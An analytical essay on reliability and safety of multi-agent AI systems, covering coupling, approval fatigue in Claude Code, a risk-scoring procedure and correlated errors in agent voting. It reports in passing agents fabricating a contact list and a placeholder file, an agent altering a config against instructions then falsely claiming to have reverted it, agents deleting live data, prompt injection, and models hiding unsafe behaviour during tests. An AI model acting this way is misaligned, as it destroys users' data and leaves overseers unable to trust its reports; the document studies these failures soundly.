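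Coupling between agents was less common. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) report on interviews they did for the Australian government with companies including insurers, banks and online marketplaces. They found that, as of mid-2026, organisations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. The main exception was coding, where one agent handed out parts of a job to several others. Customer-service systems sometimes passed a query from one agent to a specialist, but usually only one agent was active at a time.

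Organisations may also have connections that they did not choose. Agents working for different employees interact through shared documents, calendars and code. A customer may send their own agent to a service designed for people, and the company's system then includes an agent that the company does not control. Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which agents trading electricity on a smart grid start to herd and make the market volatile.

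Errors spread between agents partly because each agent tends to accept what the others send it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. A purchasing agent places rush orders for the materials, a planning agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses in three states. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions.

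There is some evidence that real systems behave this way. In a study by Barrak, which Reid and colleagues cite in their 2026 report, one agent planned a task, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, summarises a larger study by Cemri and colleagues, who examined seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. They found 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or the roles, breakdowns between agents, and errors in checking the work or deciding when to stop. Several agents often performed only slightly better than one.

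*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams of agents made roughly 10 to 30 per cent more errors than a single agent. Teams with a verification step were better at containing errors than teams whose agents worked independently. Adding links between agents therefore does not always tighten coupling in Perrow's sense, because a link to a checker can act as a buffer.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model of how a coordinator affects a team's failure rate. Suppose that *n* agents each handle part of a task, each makes an error with probability *p*, and any uncorrected error spoils the result. The chance of failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a coordinator catches and corrects each error with probability *d*, the chance of failure falls to 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ. With four agents and an error rate of 1 per cent, the team fails 3.9 per cent of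 the time without a coordinator. A coordinator that catches 80 per cent of errors reduces this to 0.8 per cent, which is lower than the error rate of a single agent.

The same paper quotes much larger "error amplification" factors from earlier work, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. These figures seem to correspond to a second measure in the scaling study, which estimates the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The first figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers if a single agent fails more than about 6 per cent of the time, because the resulting failure rate would exceed 100 per cent.

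### Safe agents in an unsafe system

Reid and colleagues conclude in their 2025 report that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The manufacturer's case illustrates this poorly because its forecasting agent was already unreliable. Its accident is closer to a component failure that tight coupling made more damaging.

Another of their invented examples fits better. A retailer's forecasting agent correctly spots a craze for old games consoles and predicts a 300 per cent rise in demand. The stock agent orders consoles, assuming prices will stay the same. The pricing agent, using the same forecast, raises prices by 250 per cent, so customers stop buying just as the shipments arrive. Each agent did its job, as the parts of the Mars Polar Lander did, but the stock and pricing agents had no link that would have let either account for the other's decision.

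The claim that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole is modest, since one example is enough to prove it. It gives companies a reason to test the assembled system, but it doesn't show how often such systems fail. Combining parts can also improve reliability, as when a coordinator makes a team more reliable than its members.

An episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files, suggests that slack alone may not stop an error from spreading. According to Reid and colleagues' 2026 report, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event in mid-2025. It asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly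 told them it did not exist.

This system had plenty of slack in time, which people used to point out the mistake. The correction failed because the agents' stored memories and the shared file kept restoring the false belief, which shows that having time to correct an error does not guarantee that the correction will last.

### What slack buys and what it costs

Some assumed numbers illustrate the trade-off for the manufacturer's chain of agents. Suppose the company runs the chain once a week, one forecast in 200 contains a tenfold mistake, and a mistake that passes through the whole chain costs $2 million. With no slack, the expected loss is $10,000 a run.

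The company could have a person approve each forecast before any orders go out. Assume this costs $1,100 a run, mostly because materials arrive later, and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the mistakes. Alternatively, the agents could act immediately but keep every order cancellable for a day. Assume suppliers charge $1,000 a run for this and managers notice half of the mistakes in time.

| Design | Cost of the slack per run | Expected loss from mistakes per run | Total |
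|---|---|---|---|
| No slack | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| One day to cancel | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Human approval | $1,100 | $2,000 | $3,100 |

Approval is the best choice here, but that depends on the size of the possible loss. If a mistake cost $200,000, the expected loss without slack would be only $1,000 a run, and even a perfect reviewer would cost more than they saved. The company also pays for the slack every week, while a mistake happens about once in four years. After three quiet years, it would have spent over $170,000 on a reviewer who had probably caught nothing, and a manager looking for savings might well remove the step.

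The result also depends on what share of mistakes the reviewer catches. In this example, approval is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 11 per cent of them. Data from Anthropic suggest that people who approve one action after another may not catch even that many.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Many users had also removed the slack that the requests provided. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing permissions for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive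 sessions began with permission checks switched off.

The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The manufacturer's reviewer, who costs $1,100 a run, would save $1,360 a run at a refusal rate of 13.6 per cent but less than $1,100 at 5 per cent.

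The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people are at work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue, and it matters for Bianchi and colleagues' proposal because a confirmation screen loosens the coupling only as long as people keep reading it.

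The automated check removes most of the waiting. Anthropic reports that business users of the new mode produce about 25 per cent more code changes, although this may be because the most productive teams adopted it first. The check is still a buffer because it can stop an action before it takes effect. In one case at Anthropic, it flagged commands that would have shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs.

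Keeping the human as a second check would have added little protection in the experiment. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, but would have caught about 16 if the two checks had failed independently. The commands the software missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise, so multiplying the two miss rates would overstate the protection from having both checks.

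People seem to be more attentive when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of its plans, against 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections were presumably about taste rather than danger, so the figure is not a detection rate. The gap still suggests that a company with limited human attention should focus it on the plan, which is also where Barrak found the most damaging errors.

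Reid and colleagues recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and setting a limit on how much each reviewer has to check. Companies can find that limit by planting known errors among the requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the company has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or hire more reviewers. Each option reduces the speed or savings that made the agents attractive.

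## Scoring the accident risk of a single AI system

A company deciding whether to deploy an AI product needs to assess that particular product, and placing "AI" as a whole on Perrow's chart is too general for that. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy published a procedure for assessing a single AI system. The analyst makes nine judgements about the system around the AI and four about the AI itself, then follows rules that turn these ratings into safety measures. The procedure doesn't require an accident record, so a company can use it before anything has gone wrong.

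### The procedure

The analyst starts by listing the AI's targets, meaning the things its output can affect. In a chemical plant, the target could be the controller's electrical signal, the valve it moves, the flow through the valve or the reaction downstream. Williams and Yampolskiy advise picking targets at very different scales because each helps the analyst identify different consequences.

Four ratings describe whether a person could step in before a malfunction becomes an accident:

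- Time delay is how long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect, to the nearest order of magnitude.
- Observability runs from 0 for a black box to 5 for a system whose relevant workings are trivial to understand.
- Human attention is the number of hours a day an operator spends monitoring the AI when nothing seems wrong, or the time between checks.
- Correctability runs from 0 to 5. It is high if operators can switch the AI off without disruption, or if a backup can take over quickly.

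For each target, the analyst then estimates the maximum damage by imagining that a hostile person has taken control of the AI to do as much harm as possible. Williams and Yampolskiy treat this figure as a cap. They expect real accidents to do much less harm, because only 8 of the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures involved any malice. The estimate depends heavily on which safeguards the analyst assumes will hold. For an AI that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant, the maximum damage could be a lost day of production, the loss of the core or harm to millions of people.

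The risk of a system accident comes from a table adapted from Perrow's chart.

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium |

Coupling here means how densely the AI is connected to other parts, much as Bianchi and colleagues define it. The time delay rating accounts for slack, but the table does not use that rating.

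Leveson and colleagues criticize Perrow's chart for covering only the likelihood of an accident, not its consequences. A second table covers the consequences, using the system's energy level and its knowledge gap, which is the difference between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it. Computers and household appliances count as low energy, transport and mining as medium, and nuclear power and space travel as high. Each cell gives the amount of damage and the most distant group of potential victims.

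| Energy level | Low knowledge gap | Medium knowledge gap | High knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | High, bystanders | High, bystanders | Catastrophic, future generations |
| **Medium** | Medium, bystanders | Medium, bystanders | High, future generations |
| **Low** | Low, staff and users | Low, staff and users | Medium, future generations |

Finally, the analyst gives the AI a separate level from 0 to 3 for its autonomy, the complexity of its goals, its potential to escape confinement and how human it seems. Level 3 is meant for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Seven rules then apply.

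| Finding | Measure |
|---|---|
| Very short time delay, with poor observability or attention | Add an oversight component or monitoring protocol, unless the effects are trivial |
| Low correctability, and the system cannot go offline | Maintain a backup that does not use AI |
| Medium or higher risk of a system accident | Reduce complexity around the AI and add centralised control |
| Significant damage possible to bystanders or future generations | Set up an ethics committee |
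| High possible damage through a target | Add conventional safeguards and human oversight |
| Any of the AI's levels is 2 or higher | Apply standard cybersecurity, as if against a weak human adversary; train staff; set up an ethics board |
| Any of the AI's levels is 3 or may reach it | Cut the AI off from networks, restrict contact with it, set up an ethics board and consult AI safety experts |

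### A robot vacuum cleaner

Williams and Yampolskiy's simplest case is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. It acts within seconds, and its owner may not check on it for weeks. They give it 3 for observability, and 5 for correctability because the owner can always clean the floor by hand.

They rate two targets, the robot's movement and the cleanliness of the floor. Movement has medium coupling, because small changes in a room can alter the robot's path, and moderate interactions, because the owner may not understand its route. Its risk of a system accident is therefore medium. A hostile person could use the robot to knock over furniture or drive it down the stairs, causing at most $200 in damage. The cleanliness of the floor has a low accident risk and a maximum damage of $0. Both targets get the mildest damage rating, and the AI is at level 0 for both.

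Because the robot acts quickly and unattended, it could swallow something valuable without anyone noticing. A camera system to detect this would cost too much, so Williams and Yampolskiy suggest telling owners to check the bag when a small item goes missing. The robot's medium accident risk also calls for centralised control, which some models already offered through a wireless link that showed the robot's map.

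According to a footnote, a similar robot caught the hair of a woman asleep on her floor, and paramedics had to free her. The harm from this ordinary accident exceeded a cap meant to include deliberate sabotage, because the estimate covered furniture, stairs and water but not a person lying down. The $200 figure is also for one robot, so a faulty update sent to a million of them could do $200 million of damage.

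### A coding agent with access to live software

This example applies Williams and Yampolskiy's procedure to an invented online shop, where a coding agent fixes bugs and releases the fixes to the live website. The scoring is illustrative and does not come from their paper.

Listing the targets is harder than for the vacuum cleaner, because an agent can often reach more than its task requires. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off approvals for their agents on machines that held credentials for live databases. Two of the agents issued commands to delete tables in those databases. This did no harm because the tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, but another task could have caused harm. The shop should therefore list everything the agent's credentials give it access to, including the customer database.

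The time delay is measured in seconds. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that an agent deleted three months of customer data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds.

Observability might be 2. Engineers can read the agent's commands and its account of what it did, but the account may be false. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that changed a configuration file against explicit instructions and then falsely reported that it had undone the change.

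Hours of supervision are a poor measure of human attention, because a developer may sit beside the agent all day without checking its work closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Experience seems to change how people supervise. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with about 750 sessions of experience let the agent run without any approvals in over 40 per cent of sessions, against roughly 20 per cent for newer users. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent.

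Correctability depends on what is being corrected, but the scheme asks for one rating for the whole system. The agent deserves a 5 by the same reasoning that gave the vacuum cleaner a 5, because engineers can switch it off and write the code themselves. But neither step would restore a deleted database. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found data loss in 170 of the 547 failures they confirmed from user reports. People rarely report harmless actions, so this share is a poor estimate of how often agents lose data.

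The hostile person in the vacuum cleaner example was hypothetical, but coding agents face real attacks through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. The software developer Simon Willison worries about this more than about accidental damage. The estimate of maximum damage does not include the likelihood that such an attack will succeed. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts worked against its newest models with an automated check in place.

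The dollar figures in the table are assumptions. They allow for an attacker who keeps the website offline for several days or publishes the customer records. The last column assumes a medium knowledge gap.

| Target | Maximum damage | Coupling, interactions | System accident risk | Damage and victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code awaiting review | $10,000 | Low, moderate | Low | Low, staff and users |
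| Live website | $1 million | High, complex | Catastrophic | Low, staff and users |
| Customer database | $5 million | High, moderate | High | Low, staff and users |

Some of the rules are sensible for the shop. It should monitor the agent, simplify its surroundings, and treat it as a weak human adversary, since an agent that acts on its surroundings and responds to the results is at autonomy level 2 or above. Because of the possible damage, the shop should also have conventional safeguards, such as backups that the agent cannot reach and a permission setting that blocks deletion. The rule about backups concerns a replacement for the AI, and it does not apply because the shop can take the agent offline.

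The risk of a worst case can differ greatly from the average. Anthropic had its model Claude rate the risk of nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10, and the average score for releasing fixes to live web applications was 3.6. Most such fixes are presumably routine, whereas Williams and Yampolskiy's procedure calls for assessing the worst one.

### How far the ratings depend on the rater

Williams and Yampolskiy concede that coupling is hard to classify and that complexity is subjective, because a process that confuses a novice may look linear to an expert. They report no test of whether two analysts would agree.

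Their ratings sometimes don't match their definitions. They call the vacuum cleaner "only poorly observable" but give it 3 out of 5. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016, gets only 2 for correctability, although switching it off caused no practical problems. They also score HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Its escape potential is level 2 for someone who knows the plot, but level 0 based on what its engineers believed before the mission, and an analyst scoring a new product is in the same position as those engineers.

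Small disagreements change the rating more often than the advice. The accident-risk table has 12 pairs of neighbouring cells, and the rating differs in 10 of them. The rule on complexity and control applies to one cell but not the other in only four pairs, because it treats medium, high and catastrophic risk alike. The advice is therefore fairly stable, but it doesn't distinguish much between systems. For example, the rule gives the same recommendation for a robot vacuum cleaner and the shop's live website.

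### Energy as a measure of damage

Energy is a reasonable guide to how much harm a refinery can do but a poor one for software, because the harm from a deleted or stolen database doesn't depend on how much power the computer uses. The shop's agent gets a low damage rating for a target whose loss would cost $5 million. Tay likewise combines a catastrophic accident risk with a low damage rating, although Williams and Yampolskiy later call its damage potential high. HAL's control of life support is also rated low, with four lives and $10 billion at stake, while its conversations with the crew get a higher damage rating because the knowledge gap there is high.

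The life-support rating is partly a mistake in applying the scheme, which lists space travel as high energy. An analyst can also avoid some of the problem by rating the physical targets an agent can reach, such as a power station whose controls it can access. But this does not help with stolen money or leaked records, and an agent with open access to the internet has no finite list of targets.

The low-energy row also has no cell for harm that stops at bystanders; it goes straight from staff and users to future generations. The shop's customers, who may not know that the agent exists, are bystanders. If the analyst rates the knowledge gap medium, the analyst has no reason under the table to involve an ethics committee. A high rating, given because so many developers use agents that nobody fully understands, would require the analyst to classify a fault in an online shop as harmful to future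 generations.

The estimate of maximum damage makes up for some of this, since it triggers safeguards at any energy level. A better replacement for energy might combine how far the damage reaches with whether anyone can undo it. Anthropic grades its coding agent's actions roughly this way. A reversible change to local files scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10.

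### The rule to centralise

Williams and Yampolskiy write that centralisation reduces complexity but increases coupling. They nevertheless recommend more centralised control for systems with medium or higher accident risk. In their table, lowering complexity by one step while raising coupling by one step never changes the risk rating, so centralising helps only if it reduces complexity more than it increases coupling. For example, medium coupling with complex interactions is rated high risk, and so is high coupling with moderate interactions.

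The rule also conflicts with Perrow's advice. The table rates a complex, loosely coupled system such as a university as medium risk, so the rule would centralise it, whereas Perrow would decentralise it. Perrow saw a dilemma in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity calls for decentralisation and tight coupling for centralisation. The rule meets only one of these needs. Williams and Yampolskiy describe the high-reliability theorists' answer, which is to centralise goals but not decisions, but none of their rules uses it.

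The shop could follow the rule by sending every agent's releases through a single gateway. Engineers could then see all the changes in one place and stop a bad one. But a fault in the gateway could hold up every release, including an urgent repair. Whether the gateway makes the shop safer depends on how often it fails and whether engineers can bypass it. The scheme doesn't cover either factor.

### Assumptions from 2021

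In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy placed most AI at autonomy level 1, alongside image classifiers and the language model GPT-2, which only turn inputs into outputs. Language models that companies run as agents no longer fit that description. Williams and Yampolskiy also thought that most research AI needed no complex safeguards because it controlled nothing important. But the mass shutdown that Anthropic's automated check prevented would also have ended AI training jobs in progress.

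Another assumption was that differences between simulators and the real world would keep narrow AI from having much effect outside its training environment. A coding agent works directly on real files and servers, so these differences do not keep it from damaging them.

The scheme's most troublesome assumption is that an AI would probably have to be AGI to seem human enough for level 3, as Williams and Yampolskiy thought. At this level, people can mistake the AI for a human in unrestricted communication, even if only in writing. Wu and colleagues already had to screen their survey for AI-written answers, because agents can pass attention checks and produce human-like text. A questionnaire is an easier test than a long conversation, but the strictest rule applies even to an AI that only "may reach" level 3.

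That rule would cut the shop's agent off from every network, so it couldn't release software. The rule would also isolate a chatbot that controls nothing, because any AI that seems human triggers it. A company using the scheme today would have to rewrite the rule so that isolation depends on what the AI can reach and damage.

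## Whether organisations can run AI with high reliability

Williams and Yampolskiy rate a product and its surroundings, but the same product can be safe in one organisation and dangerous in another. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, started from the organisation instead. He argued that powerful technology magnifies human failures as well as design errors. He concluded that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation, and that nobody should deploy AI where that is impossible.

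### What Dietterich asks of the AI and its users

Dietterich turns the five principles of high-reliability theory into requirements for AI. The system should monitor its own behaviour, its operators and its surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It should combine several different models so one model's error does not determine the outcome. Its operators should be able to predict what it will do and revise plans with it as events unfold. It should contain a model of its own expertise and its operators' expertise, so it can send each problem to the right person.

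His most ambitious proposal is that the AI should watch the team for complacency and overconfidence, and halt operations when it detects them. This helps only where stopping is safe. A sailor can halt a landing because the aircraft can go round again, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may harm the patient. Critch and Krueger's research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), describes a similar problem with shutting down many systems at once, which can be unsafe even if any one of them could be shut down safely, just as a hospital can manage if one doctor is off sick but not if all of them are.

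Dietterich uses face recognition to discuss who should deploy AI. At 15 public events, the technology helped the South Wales police catch 234 people with outstanding warrants but also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were false. Dietterich thinks a force could still use the system reliably if staff checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the errors. But he cannot imagine how to make it safe in an officer's body camera, because an officer confronting someone believed to be armed cannot stop to check whether an alarm is false.

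This is a good argument, though it draws as much on Perrow as on high-reliability theory, because it depends on how much slack the police have. They have slack between the alarm and the arrest at a public event but almost none in an armed confrontation, where better habits would not create more.

Critch and Krueger apply the same literature to the larger problem of several governments or companies overseeing powerful AI together. They take warnings from Perrow and examples of success from aircraft carriers, power plants and a California fire department. They hope someone will eventually turn high-reliability theory into quantitative principles for delegating work to AI, but do not attempt it themselves. They also warn that institutions that collaborate may become dependent on each other and entangle their operations in unexpected ways. In Perrow's terms, joint oversight could become tightly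 coupled and interactively complex.

### The conditions for high reliability

Dietterich's rule is useful only if some organisations can meet it. The organisations the Berkeley group studied had four advantages: they understood their technology, could afford safety, had outsiders watching them and found out quickly when something went wrong.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years and that aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75. The navy, a federal agency and a regulated utility did not have to undercut competitors, so they could keep staff with overlapping duties. Federal inspectors worked inside nuclear plants, and a bad landing was obvious within seconds. The space shuttle, by contrast, had just over 4,000 critical components and, at any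 time, over 3,000 waivers for them that let it fly despite unresolved problems.

The table gives a rough judgement of how far each condition holds when three kinds of organisation work with AI.

| Condition | Hospital | Police force | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-understood technology | Partly: the medicine, but not the model | Little: a supplier builds the software | Little: each model is new |
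| Resources for safety | Partly: safety competes with treating more patients | Partly: safety competes with other police work | Yes, but competitors may spend less |
| Outside scrutiny | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Quick feedback from errors | For some tasks | For false alarms only | For some errors |

Hospitals come closest to having the conditions for high reliability. Their staff are there to protect patients, and regulators and courts examine serious mistakes. A wrong dose may have visible effects within minutes, although a tumour that a model misses on a scan may go unnoticed for a year. But favourable conditions are not enough. *Safety III*, a paper on healthcare safety, notes that outside a few targeted areas, hospitals have made limited progress in reducing preventable harm since a prominent report in 1999.

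When police use facial recognition to look for wanted people, officers discover a false alarm by checking the person's identity, but nobody finds out when the software misses someone. A force that adjusts the software in response to the errors it sees will make it raise fewer alarms, and will probably miss more wanted people without knowing it.

An AI company has money and technical skill, but its technology changes too quickly for it to build up the knowledge that an aircraft carrier's crew has. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a more capable model is not automatically more reliable, so a company has to retest reliability for each model. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) judged, without a survey, that most organisations building the most advanced AI had a limited understanding of what counts as technical safety research. It recommends high-reliability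 practices as a starting point, but says AI developers will have to go beyond them.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of alignment papers that cite such scrutiny could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie wants to turn the habits of high-reliability organisations into research rules, such as requiring independent checks of the most important safety claims. He concedes that if only one company accepts such checks, it takes on a burden its competitors avoid.

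Navaie also points to a feedback problem that aircraft carriers did not have. A model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so a pass can mean either that the model is safe or that the test missed the danger.

It is also unclear how an organisation would show that it qualifies as highly reliable. Roberts proposed counting how many times it could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the number was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that a hazardous operation could fail at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation with one fatal accident a day would pass. A chatbot that gave one dangerous answer in 50,000 would also pass, although at ten million answers a day it would give 200 dangerous ones.

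Dietterich's only example of an organisation adopting high-reliability practices to run an autonomous system is the US Navy. According to Scharre, the navy adopted them on cruisers with the Aegis defence system after one of the ships, the USS *Vincennes*, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. Dietterich gives no accident figures from before and after the change. Dulac and colleagues cite the same accident as a sign that combat undermines reliability, which would make peacetime results a poor guide to performance in war. Copying the navy is also difficult because an organisation cannot simply install a safety culture.

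### Applying the principles to teams of AI agents

Some researchers now apply high-reliability theory to teams of AI agents. This avoids some human problems, since developers can give every agent the same instructions and agents do not get tired. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, suggest how coding agents could follow the theory's five principles. They have not built the complete system, and they warn that language models do not faithfully imitate people, so developers cannot simply copy a human organisation.

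In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a working system they developed at the company Lyzr. Its name comes from a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. They say it follows the five principles.

| Principle | Xian and colleagues | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Give the highest reward when the whole program runs | Assume that agents will err, and plan for recovery |
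| Reluctance to simplify | Run code before accepting a change | Split tasks up to expose possible failures |
| Sensitivity to operations | Have several agents examine critical code | Keep track of the results so far |
| Commitment to resilience | Use a separate agent to find and fix bugs | Add agents when a vote is split |
| Deference to expertise | Let agents refuse unsafe orders from a head agent | Combine the votes of several "experts" |

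Some of these translations lose the original idea. If an agent nearly deletes a database but its program runs in the end, it gets the full reward, and nothing records the near miss. Deference to expertise lets the one person on a carrier who understands a problem overrule everyone else. Voting is close to the opposite, because four agents who don't understand the problem can overrule the one that does.

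The Six Sigma Agent works in four steps:

1. A planner splits the job into small actions, each with a single correct answer that someone could check.
2. Five agents carry out each action separately. They run on cheap models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with a setting that adds some randomness to their answers.
3. Software groups the answers by meaning, so that "$5M" and "5 million" count as the same vote. If no answer has at least 60 per cent of the votes, the system adds four agents at a time, up to 13.
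4. A language model picks the answer it judges most correct and complete from the winning group, and the system passes it to the next action.

Patel and colleagues tested their system on invoices, customer-support requests and contracts. They report that one cheap agent made errors in 5 per cent of actions, five agents in 0.11 per cent, and the full system in 3.4 per million. They also report that the system cost 80 per cent less than using expensive models but increased waiting time by 47 per cent.

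However, according to an appendix, the error rates were calculated from a probability formula, so they are predictions more than measurements. The company would need to test about 880,000 actions without an error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 3.4 per million.

The design also falls short of the formula. Three votes out of five is 60 per cent, so under the stated rule a wrong 3–2 majority wins without more agents joining. Elsewhere the paper treats 3–2 votes as contested, but even if every such vote brought in more agents, four of the first five could still agree on a wrong answer about 30 times in a million.

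### Errors that all the copies share

A more basic problem is that the formula assumes independent errors. Suppose five copies of a model each err 5 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. The vote goes wrong if at least three copies err together. If their errors are independent, the probability is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12 per cent.

Suppose that one of those five percentage points comes from errors that all the copies share, such as a false belief acquired in training. In 1 per cent of cases, all five are wrong. In the other 99 per cent, each copy errs independently about 4 per cent of the time, which produces a wrong majority in about 0.06 per cent of cases. The total is about 1.1 per cent, nine times the rate when all errors are independent.

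| Number of copies | Wrong majority, all errors independent | Wrong majority, one percentage point shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 1.00% |

Extra copies can remove only independent errors. Going from five copies to 13 makes the vote over 1,000 times more reliable in the middle column but hardly changes its reliability in the last one. Shared errors are also harder to notice. About 94 per cent of the wrong results from five copies would be unanimous, so a system that requests help only when its agents disagree would miss them.

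A shared error is therefore a common-mode failure in Perrow's sense, like the loss of the backup generators at Fukushima.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula. If *N* agents are each right with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' results is *ρ*, the variance of the share that are right is

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) / *N*.

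By this measure, *N* agents are worth *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. In the example with one shared percentage point, *ρ* is about 0.19, so five copies are worth about 2.8 independent agents and a million copies are worth about 5.

That example may be optimistic. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They estimated the correlation between underlying tendencies to err, which is a different measure from *ρ* above and usually gives higher values. The median correlation was 1.00 when they asked the same model repeatedly, so voting gained almost nothing. It was about 0.6 between models from different families. Under their formula for identical voters, a committee of unlimited size would still be wrong about 1.7 per cent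 of the time if its agents had a 5 per cent error rate and a correlation of 0.6.

Mixing models is therefore better than copying one, but it does not make errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

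*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the others often outvoted it. Aircraft carrier crews knew who the expert was, but someone using several models would still have to know in advance which one to trust.

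Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.08 between the errors of different model families. Even at that level, their own formula for correlated errors gives an error rate of up to 0.4 per cent with 13 agents, over 1,000 times the rate they report. They also state that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but the same formula then gives an error rate of nearly 5 per cent, about the same as a single agent's.

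The system's planner is another common-mode weakness. If it leaves out a step or describes one wrongly, all the agents answer the wrong question, and their agreement makes the result look more trustworthy.

Li and Hai found that most of the improvement available in their tests came from changing how many approvals a decision needs. For example, if accepting bad code does much more harm than rejecting good code, the system should require more than a bare majority. This reduces the harm from errors but does not remove the errors that reviewers share.

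To catch an error that its agents share, a team needs a check that does not depend on their beliefs. Xian and colleagues' rule that agents must run code before accepting a change is one such check, because a program can crash even if every agent approved it. The check is weaker if the same model writes both the code and the tests, since the model may misunderstand the task in the same way both times. For a legal question, the equivalent check is to look up the statute.

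## Safety and reliability as different properties of AI systems

Voting, retraining and benchmark tests all aim to make an AI system give fewer wrong answers. System safety engineers would call this an improvement in reliability, and they object that machine-learning developers often equate reliability with safety. A part of a system, such as a single model, is reliable if it meets its specification under the conditions its designers had in mind. Safety means avoiding losses, and it is a property of the whole system, including its people and rules.

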